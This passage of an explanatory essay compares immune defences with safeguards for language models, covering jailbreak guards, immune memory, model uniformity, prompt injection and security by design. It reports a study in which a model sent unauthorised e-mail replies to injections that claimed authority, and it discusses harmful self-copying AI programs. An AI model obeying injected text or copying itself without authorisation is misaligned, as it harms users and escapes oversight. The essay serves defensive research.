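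But defenders can plan too. Lymphocytes can't predict next winter's virus, so the body prepares for it with random receptors. Developers can try to anticipate what an attacker will do next and train a guard against it. DARWIN does this with an automated attacker. Attackers' ability to plan makes AI attacks less like infections, but defence isn't hopeless if developers go beyond what an immune system can do.

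### When one failure is too many

Natural selection favours an immune system that helps its owner to have more surviving children. Schrom and colleagues note that it doesn't select directly for anything else, which may be why immunity declines in old age and why the body tolerates some chronic infections. An infection that killed ten people in a million would have almost no effect on human evolution, but a deployed AI model may have to meet a much stricter standard. If a defence stops 99.999% of a million attempts to get help with a weapon, ten still succeed.

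Immune memory also helps only people who survive their first infection. Similarly, guards that learn from successful jailbreaks learn only after the model has given an answer it should have withheld. That matters little if the answer is the ending of a novel, but a great deal if it could help to kill many people.

The best reply is that the strength of a defence can depend on how bad a failure would be. Schrom and colleagues describe experiments on a small worm, *C. elegans*, in which deadly infections led the worms to evolve burdensome defences, but common, mild infections weren't enough to make those defences worthwhile. AI developers could similarly reserve their most resource-intensive checks for the most dangerous requests and rely on memory for the rest.

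For some uses, no available defence may be good enough. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to reduce the risk of prompt injection and the damage it can do, instead of hoping for a complete fix. The NCSC suggests a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### Copies with the same weakness

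Each person carries several of the hundreds of known versions of the MHC genes, so a mutation that hides a parasite from one person's immune system can expose it to another's. Copies of a language model are identical, so a jailbreak that works on one will usually work on all of them. Schrom and colleagues observe that the software market encourages this uniformity, because standard products are cheaper and easier to manage.

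Suppose 1,000 libraries use the same chatbot, and a new jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on it. Because the copies are identical, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. If each chatbot had independent weaknesses instead, about ten would fail, and the chance of no failures would be only 1 in 23,000. The average number of failures is ten in both cases.

Diversity among agents helps if the main danger is one attack taking control of all of them at once, but it makes things worse if the danger is even a single forbidden answer, because the attacker only has to find the weakest copy. MHC diversity protects a population from dying out in a single epidemic, but it doesn't prevent every infection.

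Engineers already create some diversity on purpose. Many operating systems place a program's contents at different positions in memory each time it runs, which makes them harder for an attacker to find. It's less clear how to create diversity among language models. Using different models may not be enough, since Williams-King and colleagues cite attacks that worked on models with a wide range of designs.

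However, copies of a model can also share a new defence almost at once, as the top layer of Shen and colleagues' design would do with its "vaccines". This advantage over the body may outweigh the shared weakness when the attack is known and the harm is limited. But sharing defences doesn't protect the first victim of a new attack, and a poisoned update would spread just as fast.

### Defenders without a privileged place

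The body supports its immune system, but an outside defender would get no such help. Bone marrow makes immune cells, blood supplies them with oxygen and nutrients, and most kinds of cell display fragments of their own proteins for T cells to inspect. Some people have suggested releasing defensive AI agents onto networks to hunt for harmful AI programs that copy themselves. Owners of other computers would have no reason to let these agents in, and security software might treat them as intruders. The agents would also have to use some of their resources for defence, while the harmful programs could use all of theirs to spread.

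This matters much less for a guard inside a company's own system. The company supplies the guard's computing power and can let it read every message and even the protected model's internal activity, so the guard has a privileged position much like an immune cell's.

Defensive agents on open networks would need people to grant them similar privileges. An organisation could give each agent a signed credential that network operators would recognise, and design the agent to shut down when the credential expires. A short lifetime would limit the misuse of stolen credentials but require frequent renewal. The agents might still change in harmful ways as they copied themselves. The comparison holds rather well here, because immune cells can also mutate and cause leukaemias and lymphomas.

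### "Strong" and "weak" immunity

The comparison fails partly because of popular ideas about immunity. Fagan (2026), in *Immunity for non-experts*, criticises the belief that an immune system is simply strong or weak. No single scale captures the many aspects of an immune response. Fagan builds on earlier work by Zach and Greslehner, who propose three themes in place of strength: the effect of a response depends on its context, many feedback mechanisms regulate it, and a feature that helps in one situation can do harm in another.

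Fagan suspects that many people picture the immune system as a muscle that grows with exercise and wastes away without it. One newspaper article, for instance, suggested that people who mostly stayed at home during the COVID-19 pandemic had damaged their immune systems. Fagan knows of no evidence for this.

Exposure to a virus mainly leaves memory of that virus and its close relatives. It doesn't make the immune system better at everything, though Sun and colleagues' plan to make AI safe through repeated exposure to attacks can easily suggest that it does. Yu and colleagues' retrained model fits this pattern, since it learned to refuse one attack that used pictures of text but remained vulnerable to a similar one.

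Calling a guard or a model "strong" hides similar tradeoffs, because the same system can be better at one job and worse at another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Neither model acted on any of 4,300 injections written by people. But when asked to report suspicious e-mails, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. SecAlign was also worse at respecting the user's limits in the test with paired e-mails, where it sent unauthorised replies to 88% of those that claimed authority.

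This criticism doesn't apply to immune-inspired designs that include regulation, because they already assume that more defence isn't always better. But defence is only one of the immune system's functions. Fagan also lists wound repair, the removal of cell debris and a role in normal development. A part of the immune system may therefore have features unrelated to stopping attacks, and an engineer who copies that part closely could copy those features too.

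### Removing a weakness instead of fighting over it

Williams-King and colleagues draw a different lesson from the history of computer security. They think defenders usually lose an arms race when attacks require few resources, and that it's better to design systems in which a whole class of attack is impossible.

Their main example is memory safety. Suppose a program written in C keeps a list of 100 numbers. If a faulty instruction writes to a 101st place, it may overwrite something else, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take over the computer. Williams-King and colleagues say such errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Decades of work on detecting and blocking the attacks didn't end them. Languages such as Rust and Python largely solve the problem by preventing programs from writing outside the list.

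Another option is to check the program so thoroughly that few errors remain. Williams-King and colleagues cite figures of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines for ordinary professional software, so a program of 400,000 lines would have 6,000 to 20,000. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of that size and reduced the rate to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four errors. Even so, software faults have caused some space missions to fail.

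It's much harder to do this for a language model. A computer can enforce a rule that every write must fall within the list because that rule is exact, but a rule against helping people who mean harm isn't. Prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. In *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, ITPro quotes an NCSC expert who explains that for the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that a complete fix may therefore never exist.

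Exact rules, such as the one behind Banu's trust gate, can still limit what an agent does after someone has fooled it. They protect against harmful actions much better than against harmful answers, because a chatbot has to be able to write text. They also make an agent less useful by preventing it from acting on outside information.

Williams-King and colleagues hope that an AI system could write a proof that a proposed action is safe, and that a simple program could check the proof without trusting the system that wrote it. They recognise that the difficulty is stating what to prove, since safety often depends on things that are hard to define formally, such as what people intend.

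It makes sense for developers to combine both approaches, ruling out by design whatever they can define exactly and using guards that learn for the rest. For a chatbot that only answers questions, developers can't define most of the problem exactly.

### What makes an analogy a good argument?

The argument from computer security is also an analogy, so it should meet the same standard as the argument from immunology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews attempts to set such a standard. Counting similarities doesn't work. For example, "is the same colour as" for swans has the same logical properties as "is the same length as" for lines, but it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to gather in groups because swans of the same colour do. The long table of counterparts in Shen and colleagues' proposal is therefore weak evidence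 by itself.

The philosopher Paul Bartha instead proposes two conditions. In the familiar case, the features that both cases share must be clearly connected to the further feature predicted for the new case. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it. Security by design meets both conditions for an agent's permissions. It meets them much less well for harmful answers, because it depends on an exact rule and nobody has an exact rule for which answers are harmful.

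An analogy that meets these conditions usually shows only that an idea deserves a test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and asked whether metal points would attract lightning too. He ended with "Let the experiment be made." Researchers can also come to rely on an analogy out of habit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the danger that they start to produce data that fit a misleading one. The RAILS paper may have come close to this when it compared its program's progress with a smoothed B-cell curve.

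Immune memory easily meets Bartha's first condition, because immunologists know in some detail why it protects. It protects a person only if they survived the first infection, the microbe returns, and memory cells or antibodies still recognise part of it.

Attackers reuse jailbreaks, and repeats and close variants have recognisable features. Weng and colleagues found that memory improved their agents' security and usefulness across three benchmarks and four models. The analogy therefore works for familiar attacks when the first success does little damage, but it fails for new kinds of attack, where there is nothing to recognise, and where one success would be a disaster. Experiments now provide better evidence on memory than the analogy does, and Peng and colleagues got some of the best results without using the analogy.

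Regulation also meets the first condition, since experiments on mice have shown that Tregs prevent autoimmune disease. This evidence matters because a part of the immune system may exist without doing much good. Schrom and colleagues describe a theory in which biological systems become more complex by chance, because mutations that make parts depend on each other are more common and harder to reverse than mutations that separate them.

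Regulation has trouble with the second condition. Tregs can restrain attacks on healthy tissue because they recognise the body's own molecules, and a regulatory component would need something equally reliable to recognise in harmless requests. A school maths problem is harmless whoever asks it, so a component that restrains the guard on such problems should work. But if someone asks the library's chatbot for the ending of a novel and claims to be its author, the regulatory component has no more evidence about the claim than the guard does. It may repeat the guard's mistake or make the opposite one. The analogy is a good reason to test regulation on requests that are harmless whoever makes them, but not to expect much from it when the right response depends on who is asking.

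Software may also have less need for Tregs, because developers can keep a large collection of harmless inputs and test a guard on all of them after every change, as the documentation for Slips recommends for network defence. T cells don't return to the thymus for another round of selection, although later checkpoints remove some that react to the body's own tissue. Retesting a guard would catch many false alarms before users met them. A fair experiment on regulation should therefore compare a regulated guard with one that developers retest after every change, as well as with one that has no restraint.
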